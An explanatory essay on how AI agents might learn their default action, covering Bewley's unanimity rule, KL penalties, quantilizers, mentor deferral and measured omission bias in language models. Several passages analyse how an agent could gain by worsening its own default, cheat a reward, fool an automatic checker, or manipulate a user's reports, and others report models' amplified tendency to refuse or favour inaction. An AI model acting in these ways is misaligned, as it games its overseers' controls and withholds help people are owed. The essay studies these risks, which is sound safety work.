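# Letting an AI agent learn its own default action, and the incentives that creates

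## How the default decides what an agent may do

A default is what an agent does when it lacks a good enough reason to do anything else. A person who cannot tell which of two insurance policies is better usually keeps the one they already have. Some designs for cautious artificial agents make this habit a rule. The agent keeps a set of plausible models, which are the probability models of the world it has not ruled out, and departs from the default only for an action that does better under every one of them.

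Economists developed this rule as a theory of choice, and their theories take the default as given. A machine's designer can fix its default, or the agent can learn one from records of what people do or of its own conduct. Learning creates a loop in which the data determine the default, the default determines which actions the agent may take, and those actions produce new data. An agent whose actions affect the data can change its own default, and it sometimes gains by doing so, depending on how the rule treats good and bad defaults.

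### Uncertainty that no single probability captures

The economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the difference with an urn that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. The urn holds ninety marbles, of which thirty are red and the other sixty are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and also on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse.

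A set of probabilities can represent this state of mind. Every model in the set gives red a chance of one third, but the chance of blue ranges from zero to two thirds. Philosophers call this a credal set, and the encyclopedia compares it to a committee whose members each hold one complete opinion.

How far people reason this way is unsettled. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (*Ever since Ellsberg*, 2026) analysed the investment choices of 154 people who knew the probability of only one of three outcomes. They scored each person by the share of their budget not wasted through inconsistent choices. Under ordinary expected utility, 28.6 percent of subjects scored above 0.9, compared with 68.2 percent under a broad class of theories that allows several probabilities at once. The broad class includes expected utility, so it was bound to fit at least as well. The subjects also differed so much that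 no single theory described them all.

A machine needs an explicit rule for building its set of world-models. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines one for an idealised agent that learns from rewards. The agent ranks its world-models by their probability given everything it has observed, then adds them to the set, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, say 95 percent. A higher threshold brings in more models and makes the agent more cautious.

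### Bewley's rule

Standard decision theory assumes completeness, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. In *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986, published in a journal in 2002), Bewley replaced completeness with an assumption of inertia, under which the agent accepts an alternative only if it prefers it to the status quo.

Write P for the set of plausible models, d for the default, a for some other action and u for the agent's utility function, which scores outcomes. E_p[u(a)] is then the utility the agent expects from a if model p is correct. The agent may leave d for a only if

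E_p[u(a)] > E_p[u(d)] for every p in P.

The actions that pass this unanimity rule form the permitted set of the default d. The rule compares each action with d under one model at a time. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) writes a weak form of the rule as a worst-case margin, requiring that the smallest advantage of a over d under any model in P be at least zero. The default affects the choice only because the models disagree. If P holds just one model, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility, and the agent leaves the default for any better action.

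The urn example illustrates that power. Suppose an agent holds a ticket that pays 1 if the marble is blue, and someone offers to swap it for a ticket that pays 1 if the marble is red. Blue is the better bet under some models and red is better under others, so the agent keeps the blue ticket. If it had started with the red ticket, it would have kept that instead. A small bonus for swapping wouldn't change its choice, though it would if the agent were merely indifferent. The blue ticket could be worth as much as 2/3, so the red ticket has to pay more than 2 before the agent will swap. An agent that starts with the red ticket won't swap it for the blue one, however large the prize, because one plausible model has no blue marbles in the urn.

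### Two ideals on a line

From here on, we use a simpler case in which actions are points on a line. The ideal action is 3 under model A and 7 under model B. Under each model, the agent's loss is the distance between its action and the ideal. The agent does not know which model is right.

A default of 0 has a loss of 3 under model A, where actions strictly between 0 and 6 have a smaller loss. Its loss is 7 under model B, where the range of better actions is 0 to 14. The permitted set is the overlap of these ranges, which is every action strictly between 0 and 6. The table repeats the calculation for other defaults, and all ranges exclude their endpoints.

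| Default | Improves on it under model A | Improves on it under model B | Permitted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | (−4, 10) | (−4, 18) | (−4, 10) |
| 0 | (0, 6) | (0, 14) | (0, 6) |
| 5 | (1, 5) | (5, 9) | empty |
| 10 | (−4, 10) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) |

With a default of 5, the agent stays put. The same is true for every default from 3 to 7, because any move would take the agent further from at least one of the two ideals. For a default d below 3, the permitted set runs from d to 6 − d, so each step to the left widens it by two.

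Adding models can shrink the set of permitted actions but never enlarge it. If we add a model C with its ideal at −1, the actions that improve on a default of 0 under C lie between −2 and 0. None of them is in (0, 6), the agent's previous range, so the agent now has no room to move from the default. The long-standing complaint against the rule is that it is too restrictive. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) calls it a demanding standard that leaves many pairs of options unranked.

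### Why a worse default licenses more

The default of −4 is worse than the default of 0 under both models, with losses of 7 and 11 compared with 3 and 7. It also has the larger permitted set, and this relationship does not depend on the particular numbers in the example.

Take two defaults, d and d′, and suppose d′ is worse under every plausible model, so that E_p[u(d)] > E_p[u(d′)] for every p in P. Let a be any action in the permitted set of d, so that E_p[u(a)] > E_p[u(d)] for every p. Chain the two inequalities together and, for every p,

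E_p[u(a)] > E_p[u(d)] > E_p[u(d′)].

So a is also in the permitted set of d′. The worse default, d′, therefore allows every action that the better default, d, allows. It also allows at least one more action, d itself, because d beats d′ under every model but cannot beat itself.

The proof requires d′ to be worse under *every* model. A default of 0 is better under model A and a default of 10 is better under model B, and their permitted sets, (0, 6) and (4, 10), overlap without either containing the other. Making a default worse under only one model may therefore permit some new actions while ruling out others.

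*A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) reaches the same structure in the opposite direction, starting from conditions on observable choices. A decision-maker who satisfies those conditions chooses in two stages. The status quo x first limits the options to a set Q(x), and the person then picks the option with the highest utility in that set.

In Masatlioglu and Ok's most general model, the screen at one status quo need not be related to the screen at another. A person might be willing to leave x only for y, but willing to leave y for anything. To rule this out, they add a stronger condition. If a person picks y from a menu when x is the status quo, then y must be their only choice from that menu when y is the status quo. Together with the model's other conditions, this implies that if y passes the screen at x, and z passes the screen at y, then z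 passes the screen at x. This gives the chain of inequalities above, derived here from conditions on behaviour.

When there are finitely many options, their screen is very close to Bewley's. An option survives only if it scores at least as well as the status quo on every criterion in a list. The algebra is almost the same as Bewley's, but the criteria need not be probability models (for a job they might be pay and location), and an option may tie with the status quo on a criterion, whereas Bewley's rule requires a strict improvement.

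Their second stage matters as well, because the agent still has to choose from the permitted set. Gerasimou (2015), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias*, proposes a different rule for this choice, which is to take an option that beats the status quo and that no other available option beats. If the options are the whole numbers on the line, an agent with a default of 0 ends up at 3, 4 or 5, while one with a default of −4 can end up anywhere from 3 to 7. An agent that would like to be at 7 can therefore get there from the worse default but not from the better one, which could give it an incentive to make its own default worse.

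The nesting survives under both a stricter and a looser rule, though the sizes of the allowed sets differ. This is because a default that is worse under every model has both a worse worst case and a worse best case. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, study an agent that leaves the status quo only if the alternative at its worst beats the status quo at its best. From a default of 0, this stricter rule allows only (4, 6). *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* uses a looser rule, comparing worst case with worst case and best case with best case, which allows (0, 10).

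The effect disappears if the agent ignores the default altogether. Cohen and Hutter's agent picks the policy whose worst-case reward is highest. On the line, it goes to 5, where the larger of the two losses is smallest, wherever it started. It still has a fallback, because it sometimes lets a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe, make the decision. It defers more often the more the mentor might achieve beyond the agent's own worst-case estimate.

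### Where a default can come from

In the oldest approach in AI safety, the designer picks the default, which is usually to do nothing. Much of this work concerns side effects. The designer subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward based on how far the world has moved from where it would be under the default. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing suits a cleaning robot but is disastrous for a car on a highway. An expert can sometimes write a safer policy by hand, but Lindner et al. consider the general problem unsolved for any task that needs continuous control.

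A bad fixed default also permits bad behavior, much as the proof would suggest. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. If the default is to do nothing, spilling coffee inside the car carries no penalty compared with the crash, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. "Follow the road" would be a better default, but it is hard to define in a way that carries over to other tasks.

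Learning a default is appealing because nobody has to define it. The agent can learn from people by training on records of what a trusted demonstrator did, as when it learns "follow the road" from drivers. It can also learn from its own record and treat what it usually does as the thing to do when in doubt. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) leans toward this second approach when it recommends that an AI system prefer solutions "already used and approved in the past". Approval is important here because without it, the agent's past choices become its future default whether or not anyone liked them.

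### Base policies and KL divergence

Data rarely yield a single default action. Drivers on the same road do different things, and a model trained on their behavior gives each action a probability. A base policy is a distribution over actions that serves as the default.

Replacing such a distribution with its average can change what the agent may do. Suppose that on the line the demonstrators chose 0 half the time and 10 half the time. The average is 5, and if that is the default, the agent may not depart from it. If the default is the distribution itself, its expected loss is 5 under both model A and model B, and the agent may take any action between 2 and 8, since each has a lower loss under both models.

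In practice designers rarely pair a base policy with the unanimity rule. They let the agent chase reward and limit how far its policy may drift from the base, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe this as the standard approach for language models. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions p and q over a finite set of actions z,

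KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(z) ln( p(z) / q(z) ).

Suppose the base policy takes a safe action 90 percent of the time and a risky one 10 percent of the time, and the agent proposes to take each half the time. Then

KL(proposed ‖ base) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51.

Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.37, so the order matters. It matters most when the base policy never takes the risky action. KL(proposed ‖ base) is then infinite, by the convention that *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) sets out, while the swapped version is only 0.69. Designers who want to keep the agent from doing things the base policy would not do therefore put the proposed policy first.

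A common method maximises expected reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β keeps the agent closer to the base policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimal policy, which multiplies each action's base probability by exp(R/β), where R is the action's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. An action with zero base probability therefore stays at zero whatever its reward. Any other action starts from its base probability and becomes more likely as its reward rises.

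The quality of the base policy also affects how often the agent can take the risky action. Suppose a designer caps the divergence at 0.51. With the base policy above, the agent can take the risky action up to half the time. With a base policy that takes it only 1 percent of the time, the same cap limits the agent to taking it about 22 percent of the time.

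## Learning the default from human demonstrations

To learn a default from people, a designer starts with a record of the situations a demonstrator faced and what they did in each. The designer then needs a way to predict what the demonstrator would do in new situations, and a limit on how far the agent may depart from that prediction. A few designs skip the prediction and keep a person available to decide instead.

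### Copying the demonstrator

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as a prediction problem. Its input is a list of pairs (s, a), in which s is a situation and a is the action the demonstrator took there. The designer chooses a family of policies, such as neural networks of a given size, and a computer searches the family for the policy π that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. This is the method of maximum likelihood, and in practice it means maximising

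Σ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

over all the pairs in the record. The output is a single policy, which gives a probability for every action in every situation, including situations that never came up in the record.

If the policy is a table with a separate entry for each situation, the best fit gives each action the frequency observed in the demonstrations. If drivers overtook a slow tractor on one occasion in ten, the clone overtakes with probability 0.1. If they never overtook, the probability is zero, and no reward can raise it under a KL penalty. Neural networks usually give every action some probability, so an action the drivers never took gets a small probability that depends on how the network generalises.

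Language-model developers use the same method on text and call it supervised fine-tuning. The situation is the prompt and the answer so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The policy learns the demonstrators' mistakes along with what they got right.

### Keeping several models of the demonstrator

Cloning returns one policy even when the record fits several others almost as well. Bayesian imitation keeps all of them. Its input is the same record plus a list of demonstrator models, each with a prior weight. (Demonstrator models predict what a person will do, whereas the plausible models in the unanimity rule predict what the world will do.) The imitator multiplies each model's prior weight by the probability that the model gave to the recorded actions, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the models' predictions,

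ξ(a | s) = Σ w(ν | record) ν(a | s),

where the sum runs over the demonstrator models ν and w(ν | record) is the updated weight of each.

Suppose there are two models of a driver. The cautious model never overtakes, the bold model overtakes half the time, and they start with equal weight. The driver then meets three tractors and stays behind each one. That record has probability 1 under the cautious model and 1/8 under the bold one, so their weights become 8/9 and 1/9, and the mixture of the two overtakes with probability 1/18, or about 5.6 percent. A cloned table would give overtaking a probability of zero on the same record. If the driver stays behind ten tractors in total, the mixture's probability falls to about 0.05 percent, but not to zero.

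In their 2024 paper on KL penalties, Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrator and halves a model's prior weight for each extra bit in its program. In an unfamiliar situation, this imitator must give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit this.

*Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (2019) applies the idea on a practical scale. The method represents candidate policies as programs and gives simpler ones more prior weight. Keeping the full set of weighted policies gave modest gains over using only the most probable policy. The method takes the action with the highest probability in the mixture, so its default is one action per situation and doesn't reproduce the variety in the demonstrator's behavior.

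### Quantilizers

An agent that sampled from a good imitation would do about as well as the demonstrator. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) is designed to do better while limiting what can go wrong. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, suggests a base policy that weights each action by how likely a human is to perform it.

A quantilizer takes three inputs: a base policy D, a score for each action, and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by score and works down from the best until the actions it has passed have a combined base probability of q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. Each action above the cut-off therefore has probability D(a)/q, and each action below it has probability zero. An action that straddles the cut-off counts only for the part of its probability that fits inside the top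 fraction. So for every action a,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q,

where Q is the quantilizer's policy. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a short proof along these lines.

The same limit carries over from actions to their outcomes. Let e be the probability of some outcome under the base policy, and let P(outcome | a) be its probability after action a. Then

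Q(outcome) = Σ Q(a) P(outcome | a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) P(outcome | a) = e/q.

With q = 0.1, an outcome that happens once in a thousand times under the base policy happens at most once in a hundred times under the quantilizer. The worst case, a tenfold increase, occurs if one of a hundred equally likely plans cheats and so gets the highest score. A maximiser always picks that plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random among the best ten plans, so it cheats 10 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the base policy. If the base policy cheated 10 percent of the time or more, the bound would be at least 1 and would not limit how often the quantilizer could cheat.

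Much of the argument's appeal is that nobody has to list the bad outcomes in advance. It also applies to any hidden cost that is never negative. The expected cost under a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times the expected cost under the base policy. MIRI reports Taylor's proof that no other strategy does better within this kind of limit on cost.

Carey uses the limit to derive a bound on overall performance. Suppose the agent's true performance is the score it can see plus a hidden part, and the demonstrators lose at most k on the hidden part on average. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected visible score minus k/q. Imitation guarantees at least the demonstrators' average visible score minus k. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the quantilizer has the better guarantee only if its expected visible score exceeds the demonstrators' average by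 more than 9.

The condition on the hidden part means that the visible score may make an action look better than it is, but never worse. If the hidden part can instead be arbitrarily good but has a limit on how bad it can be, either plain imitation or plain maximisation has the best guarantee. If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also built quantilizers from human play in three simulated tasks, each with a visible reward that differed from the real goal. In one, the real goal was for a hopping robot to stay up and move forward, but the visible reward was for leaning forward. Carey ranked the recorded runs by visible reward, kept the top fraction and trained an agent to imitate them. In all three tasks, reinforcement learners trained on the visible reward scored well on it but did badly at the real goal, and the quantilizers did better at the real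 goal than they did.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. On the hopping task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than the imitator, while larger values of q made little difference. On the other two tasks, a car stuck between hills and a pinball game, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the theorem. But the theorem assumes access to the base policy, and Carey had 380 recorded pinball trajectories, so the top tenth contained only 38.

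### The penalty in language-model training

Language-model developers more often use the KL penalty from the previous section. For a prompt x and an answer y, the objective for a policy π is

J(π) = E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)),

where the expectation is over answers drawn from π, R is the reward, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the developers of InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, first fine-tuned a language model on demonstrations. They then trained a reward model on people's preferences between answers, and finally trained the language model against that reward with the penalty in place. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) write in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that the reference is usually a frozen copy of the model from right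 after supervised fine-tuning. The default is therefore a behaviour clone of the demonstrators. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes the same sequence when the reward comes from a program that checks answers. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) instead uses the base model, from before fine-tuning, as the reference, so the default reflects general text more than demonstrations of the task.

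How much the penalty restrains the model depends on the size of the reward relative to β. Suppose the reference model gives probability 0.001 to some answer, the reward for that answer is 1, and every other answer gets 0. Under the optimal policy, its new probability is

0.001 e^(1/β) / (0.999 + 0.001 e^(1/β)).

With β = 1 this is about 0.3 percent, and with β = 0.1 it is about 96 percent. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose the answer at most 1 percent of the time, however large its reward, because it limits how much any single action's probability can grow. The KL penalty depends instead on the average departure, and a large enough reward can outweigh it.

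*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes a related point about models that learn to fool an automatic checker. The penalty for diverging from the reference model limits how far the policy moves, but not in which direction. It keeps cheating rare only if cheating was rare under the reference model and the policy has stayed close to it.

The penalty is less widely used than when Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024, at least among developers who publish their methods. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes dropping the penalty as common practice. Its developers removed the penalty to allow less restricted updates, and found that this caused neither instability nor over-optimisation, in which a model raises its reward in ways its designers did not intend. The Chinese company DeepSeek varies the penalty's strength by subject, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025)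 reports that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics.

Some later teams leave it out for more mundane reasons. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) states the standard objective but sets β to zero, following other recent work. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without it because the model and its reference would not both fit in memory on the developers' two graphics processors.

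Others keep the penalty, mostly for stability. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) kept it even though it had little effect on the final score. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing it caused GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, to collapse when rewards came only at the end of a task. But the penalty in that experiment tied the policy to the recent version of itself that had generated the training data. The result is therefore evidence that a penalty can stabilize training, but it has little bearing on whether the policy should stay near human demonstrations.

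*ARMOR* (2026) still calls the penalty the standard defence against over-optimisation, but notes that DAPO, a prominent variant of GRPO, removes it. *ARMOR* also reports that early systems subtracted the penalty from the reward, while training for reasoning now often puts it in a separate term of the loss so that it does not count against long answers.

If a team drops the penalty, the demonstrations still determine where training starts. But nothing in the objective then pulls the model back toward them, so they are no longer a default in the sense used here.

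### Leaving the decision to a live mentor

A prediction of what someone would do can be wrong, and one way to avoid this problem is to let the person act. For Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, the default is the mentor's actual choice, and the agent needs a prediction only to decide when to ask the mentor to choose.

The agent holds weighted sets of world-models and mentor-models, and updates the second from the choices the mentor makes when asked. At each step Cohen and Hutter have it compare three numbers:

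- X is the value of following the mentor, according to one mentor-model and one world-model drawn at random by weight.
- Y is the value of the agent's own best policy in the worst case across its plausible models.
- Z is a random positive number.

The agent defers if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0. Suppose values run from 0 to 1, X is 0.7, Y is 0.4, and Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The agent then defers when Z is below 0.3, which happens 15 percent of the time. If X were 0.4 or less, it would never defer. Because Z is random, the agent sometimes asks even when the mentor's expected advantage is small, so it continues to learn from the answers.

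The second condition, Y = 0, covers cases in which every policy available to the agent might be worthless. It plays a large part in Cohen and Hutter's main safety result. Take some event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. One of the agent's world-models matches the true world exactly until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. No data collected before the event can distinguish this model from the true one, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably keep it in the plausible set. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or hands the decision to the mentor. The designer never has to describe the event, but the theorem does not protect against the mentor causing it.

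In the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. It can still behave differently from the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward of tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. The main practical drawback is that the full version of the agent is computationally intractable except with very simple sets of models.

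*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an agent that only imitates a live demonstrator. The agent keeps the most probable models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These minimum probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks the demonstrator to act.

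Between the cautious and bold driver models, the lowest probability of staying behind the tractor is 0.5 and the lowest probability of overtaking is zero. The imitator therefore stays behind half the time, asks half the time, and never overtakes on its own initiative. If it discards models with less than 1 percent of the weight, it drops the bold model after seven demonstrations without overtaking and stops asking. This closely resembles the unanimity rule, applied to models of a person. The imitator takes an action on its own initiative only if every demonstrator model it hasn't discarded gives that action some probability.

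Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tried the method in a simulated travel agency, where the demonstrator chooses restaurants for three demanding clients who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of how the demonstrator chooses. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Most steps brought no client request, and it asked for help on roughly 4 percent of those that did. The simulation favoured the method by including the true demonstrator among the imitator's models, which the paper's theorems also assume.

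### Doing no worse than the user alone

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has proposed a "Hippocratic principle" that applies the comparison with a human to the whole system. It requires that an AI not make things worse, as judged by the user's own beliefs, than they would be if the user handled them alone.

In the formal version, the user and the AI share one set of controls, and the AI can hand them to the user at any time. Let υ stand for a possible universe, drawn from the AI's prior ζ, and let V_υ(T) be the value of the situation to the user in that universe at a stopping point T. The requirement is that for every T,

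E_{υ∼ζ} [ ( E[V_υ(T) | user acts alone] − E[V_υ(T) | AI acts] )⁺ ] ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number and (x)⁺ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The term inside the outer brackets is the amount by which the AI falls short of the user in a given universe.

Because of the plus sign, a gain in one universe cannot make up for a loss in another. For example, if there are two equally likely universes, and the AI does better than the user by 10 in the first and worse by 1 in the second, it is ahead by 4.5 on average. But its expected shortfall is 0.5, so it fails the test whenever ε is below 0.5. If ε is zero, the AI must do at least as well as the user in every universe that has positive probability. This is a weak form of the unanimity rule, with the user's own conduct as the default.

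*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a more permissive threshold. It classes an agent as detrimental if it falls below a baseline, which is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent and human activity continues as before. The AI in the example above would pass because the definition averages over everything the designer is uncertain about before comparing.

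An AI can satisfy the Hippocratic principle trivially by always leaving the controls with the user. To show that a useful AI could satisfy it too, Kosoy describes a protocol that quantilizes over short stretches of time. The user reports their estimated chances of succeeding or failing at the task by each future date if they carry on alone. The AI learns to predict both the user's actions and these reports. It then quantilizes with the user's policy as the base, scoring each short course of action by the chance of success the user will report at the end.

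The AI might raise the report by manipulating the user or hacking the channel through which the report arrives. Kosoy counts either as failing the task, so if the user accurately reports a 1 percent chance of failing soon, the user's own policy leads to manipulation or hacking in that period at most 1 percent of the time. By the quantilizer bound, an AI using a fraction of 0.2 leads to either at most 0.01/0.2, or 5 percent, of the time. The periods have to be short because people want help with tasks they expect to fail at eventually. A 90 percent chance of failure over a year would make the bound useless, but the chance of failing today may be small. After each period, the user makes a new report and the AI can repeat the process.

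One objection to this repetition is that a quantilizer's guarantee gets much worse if the agent quantilizes again at every step. An AI that is better than the user at evaluating actions could steer toward its own goal through a series of choices that each look ordinary. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, each of which the user takes 10 percent of the time, so the user causes it once in a thousand attempts. An AI that quantilized once over complete three-step plans, with q = 0.1, would cause it at most 1 percent of the time. If the AI quantilized separately at each step and the required action scored highest each time, it would cause the disaster every time.

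Kosoy replied that each round of the protocol aims only at the report the user will make at the end of that round, not at a distant goal. The critic accepted this but remarked that the protocol then relies heavily on the reports.

The three-step example supports both of them. By the third step, the user is one ordinary action away from disaster, with a 10 percent chance of taking it. An accurate report would show this, and the AI would have to choose a much larger fraction or return the controls. If the user did not notice the danger, the report would stay reassuring and the AI would have no reason to stop. Even with accurate reports, risk accumulates over rounds, so ten rounds at 1 percent each allow a total risk of up to 10 percent.

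The protocol also limits how much the AI can achieve. Kosoy expects that it would play chess far better than its user but worse than an unrestricted program, because it can only choose moves the user had some chance of making.

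## Errors and gaps the default takes from its training data

An agent that copies people also copies their mistakes. Other errors come from the way a designer fits a policy to people's actions, and from situations and choices missing from the record, which is never complete.

### A preference for doing nothing

People often judge it worse to cause harm by acting than to allow equal harm by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. Status quo bias is a related preference for whatever option is already in place. A model that imitated people perfectly would show both biases to the same degree as people do, but language models often show them more strongly.

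Researchers usually test a model for omission bias by posing the same choice twice and reversing what happens if the person deciding does nothing. Counting how often the model recommends inaction wouldn't measure the bias, since inaction is sometimes right. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who has badly injured a deer and a friend who can put it down. In one version the friend will do it only if the driver says to, and in the other the friend will do it unless the driver objects. The model says whether the driver should tell the friend to go ahead in the first version, and whether the driver should object in the second. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end would answer yes and then no. A model that answers no both times favours inaction whether or not the deer is put down.

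Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with people. In a study with 285 participants, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people in moral dilemmas. A second study, with 474 participants, replicated this and found that most models also leaned toward answering "no", so that rewording a question could reverse their advice. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports a yes–no gap of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models. It also reports that, on questions about helping others, the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it only required carrying on as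 before. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

Lee and colleagues ran a larger test, with 218 paired dilemmas and eight models. The share of pairs in which a model answered no twice ranged from 6.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 percent for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49.1 percent at 8 billion parameters to 11 percent at 70 billion. Despite its low rate, Gemini showed the opposite bias, answering yes twice in 22.7 percent of pairs.

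These rates probably overstate omission bias in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which simulated followers of five moral philosophies disagreed. The average rate was about 30 percent on those dilemmas and 12 percent on the ones they left out. Inaction is also the "no" answer in both versions of every question, so the test can't separate omission bias from the tendency to answer "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. The eight models are small or old by late-2026 standards.

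At least one model also exaggerates status quo bias. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) put choices to 1,100 people through a chatbot, then had GPT models play the same people. One choice was between two college jobs, and they varied which job the person already held. They measured the effect with Cohen's h, which is 0 when two percentages are equal and about 3.14 when one is 0 and the other 100. After a simple conversation, h was 0.46 for people and 2.78 for GPT-4.1, whose simulated participants nearly always kept the job they already held. On an investment choice, neither people nor GPT-4.1 showed a significant effect. GPT-5 matched the human pattern less reliably than GPT-4.1 did.

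Some of the exaggeration may come from running the models at temperature zero, as Pilli and Nallur did, because a model then always gives its most probable answer. If a model assigns each professor a 60 percent chance of staying, all of its professors stay. A default that always takes the demonstrator's most probable action would exaggerate a mild bias in the same way.

Models also favour options labelled as the default. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, used a game in which players pay to look inside baskets of prizes before choosing one. The label raised the probability that people chose the default basket from 0.51 to 0.88. For GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini it rose to 1.0, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed near the human level. Following the label made sense, since the default basket had the most prizes and players earned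 more when they saw the label. But a later version of the study tested fourteen models and found that most also followed misleading cues more than people did. In that version, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, models that used more computation for reasoning behaved more like people.

The wording around a default can matter more than the choice of model. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, gave seven models a pre-filled number in a game about sharing a resource. Pre-filling the number raised the probability the models gave it by an average of 0.42 under the most permissive wording and 0.70 under the strongest. For one pre-filled value that no sensible strategy recommends, GPT-5.4 gave a probability of 0.27 under one wording and 0.88 under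 another. So if a designer builds a default by asking a language model what a person would do, the answer will probably depend on how the question presents the current arrangement.

It isn't settled which stage of training produces these biases. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 and, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), found that the version tuned as a chatbot showed both the omission and yes–no biases, while the pretrained version did not. That is a reason to prefer a reference model from before chatbot tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) instead traces cognitive biases mainly to pretraining. Both findings could be right, since different biases may have different origins.

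Models can also pick up a preference from behavior that doesn't show one. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and a Qwen model that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value and that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would take the larger sum, so the choice isn't evidence of which currency people like, but the models still favored Tenits. They also became more averse to losses after reading research that reported strong loss aversion, even though the research described it as a bias. The prompt had told them to use only the information provided, so some of this was instruction-following. Still, the results suggest that labelling a bias in the training record may not stop an agent from copying it.

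### Averaging people who disagree

Averaging the demonstrators' actions can produce a bad default even when every demonstrator behaves well. Suppose half the drivers pass an obstacle two metres to the left and half pass it two metres to the right. A designer who fits a single position x by minimising the squared error Σ(x − xᵢ)² gets the mean of the recorded positions, which is where the obstacle is.

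Fitting a bell curve instead of a point doesn't help much. If each group of drivers varies around its own path with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the best-fitting single curve is centred on the obstacle and has a standard deviation of about 2.02 metres. If the obstacle extends one metre to each side, a policy that samples from the curve hits it 38 percent of the time, while fewer than one in a thousand of the drivers hit it.

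A policy that can represent two separate peaks avoids the collision if it also sticks to its choice. If it picks left or right again at each step, without a record of which way it has already turned, three choices in a row agree only a quarter of the time. Language models largely avoid this problem because each new word depends on the words already written.

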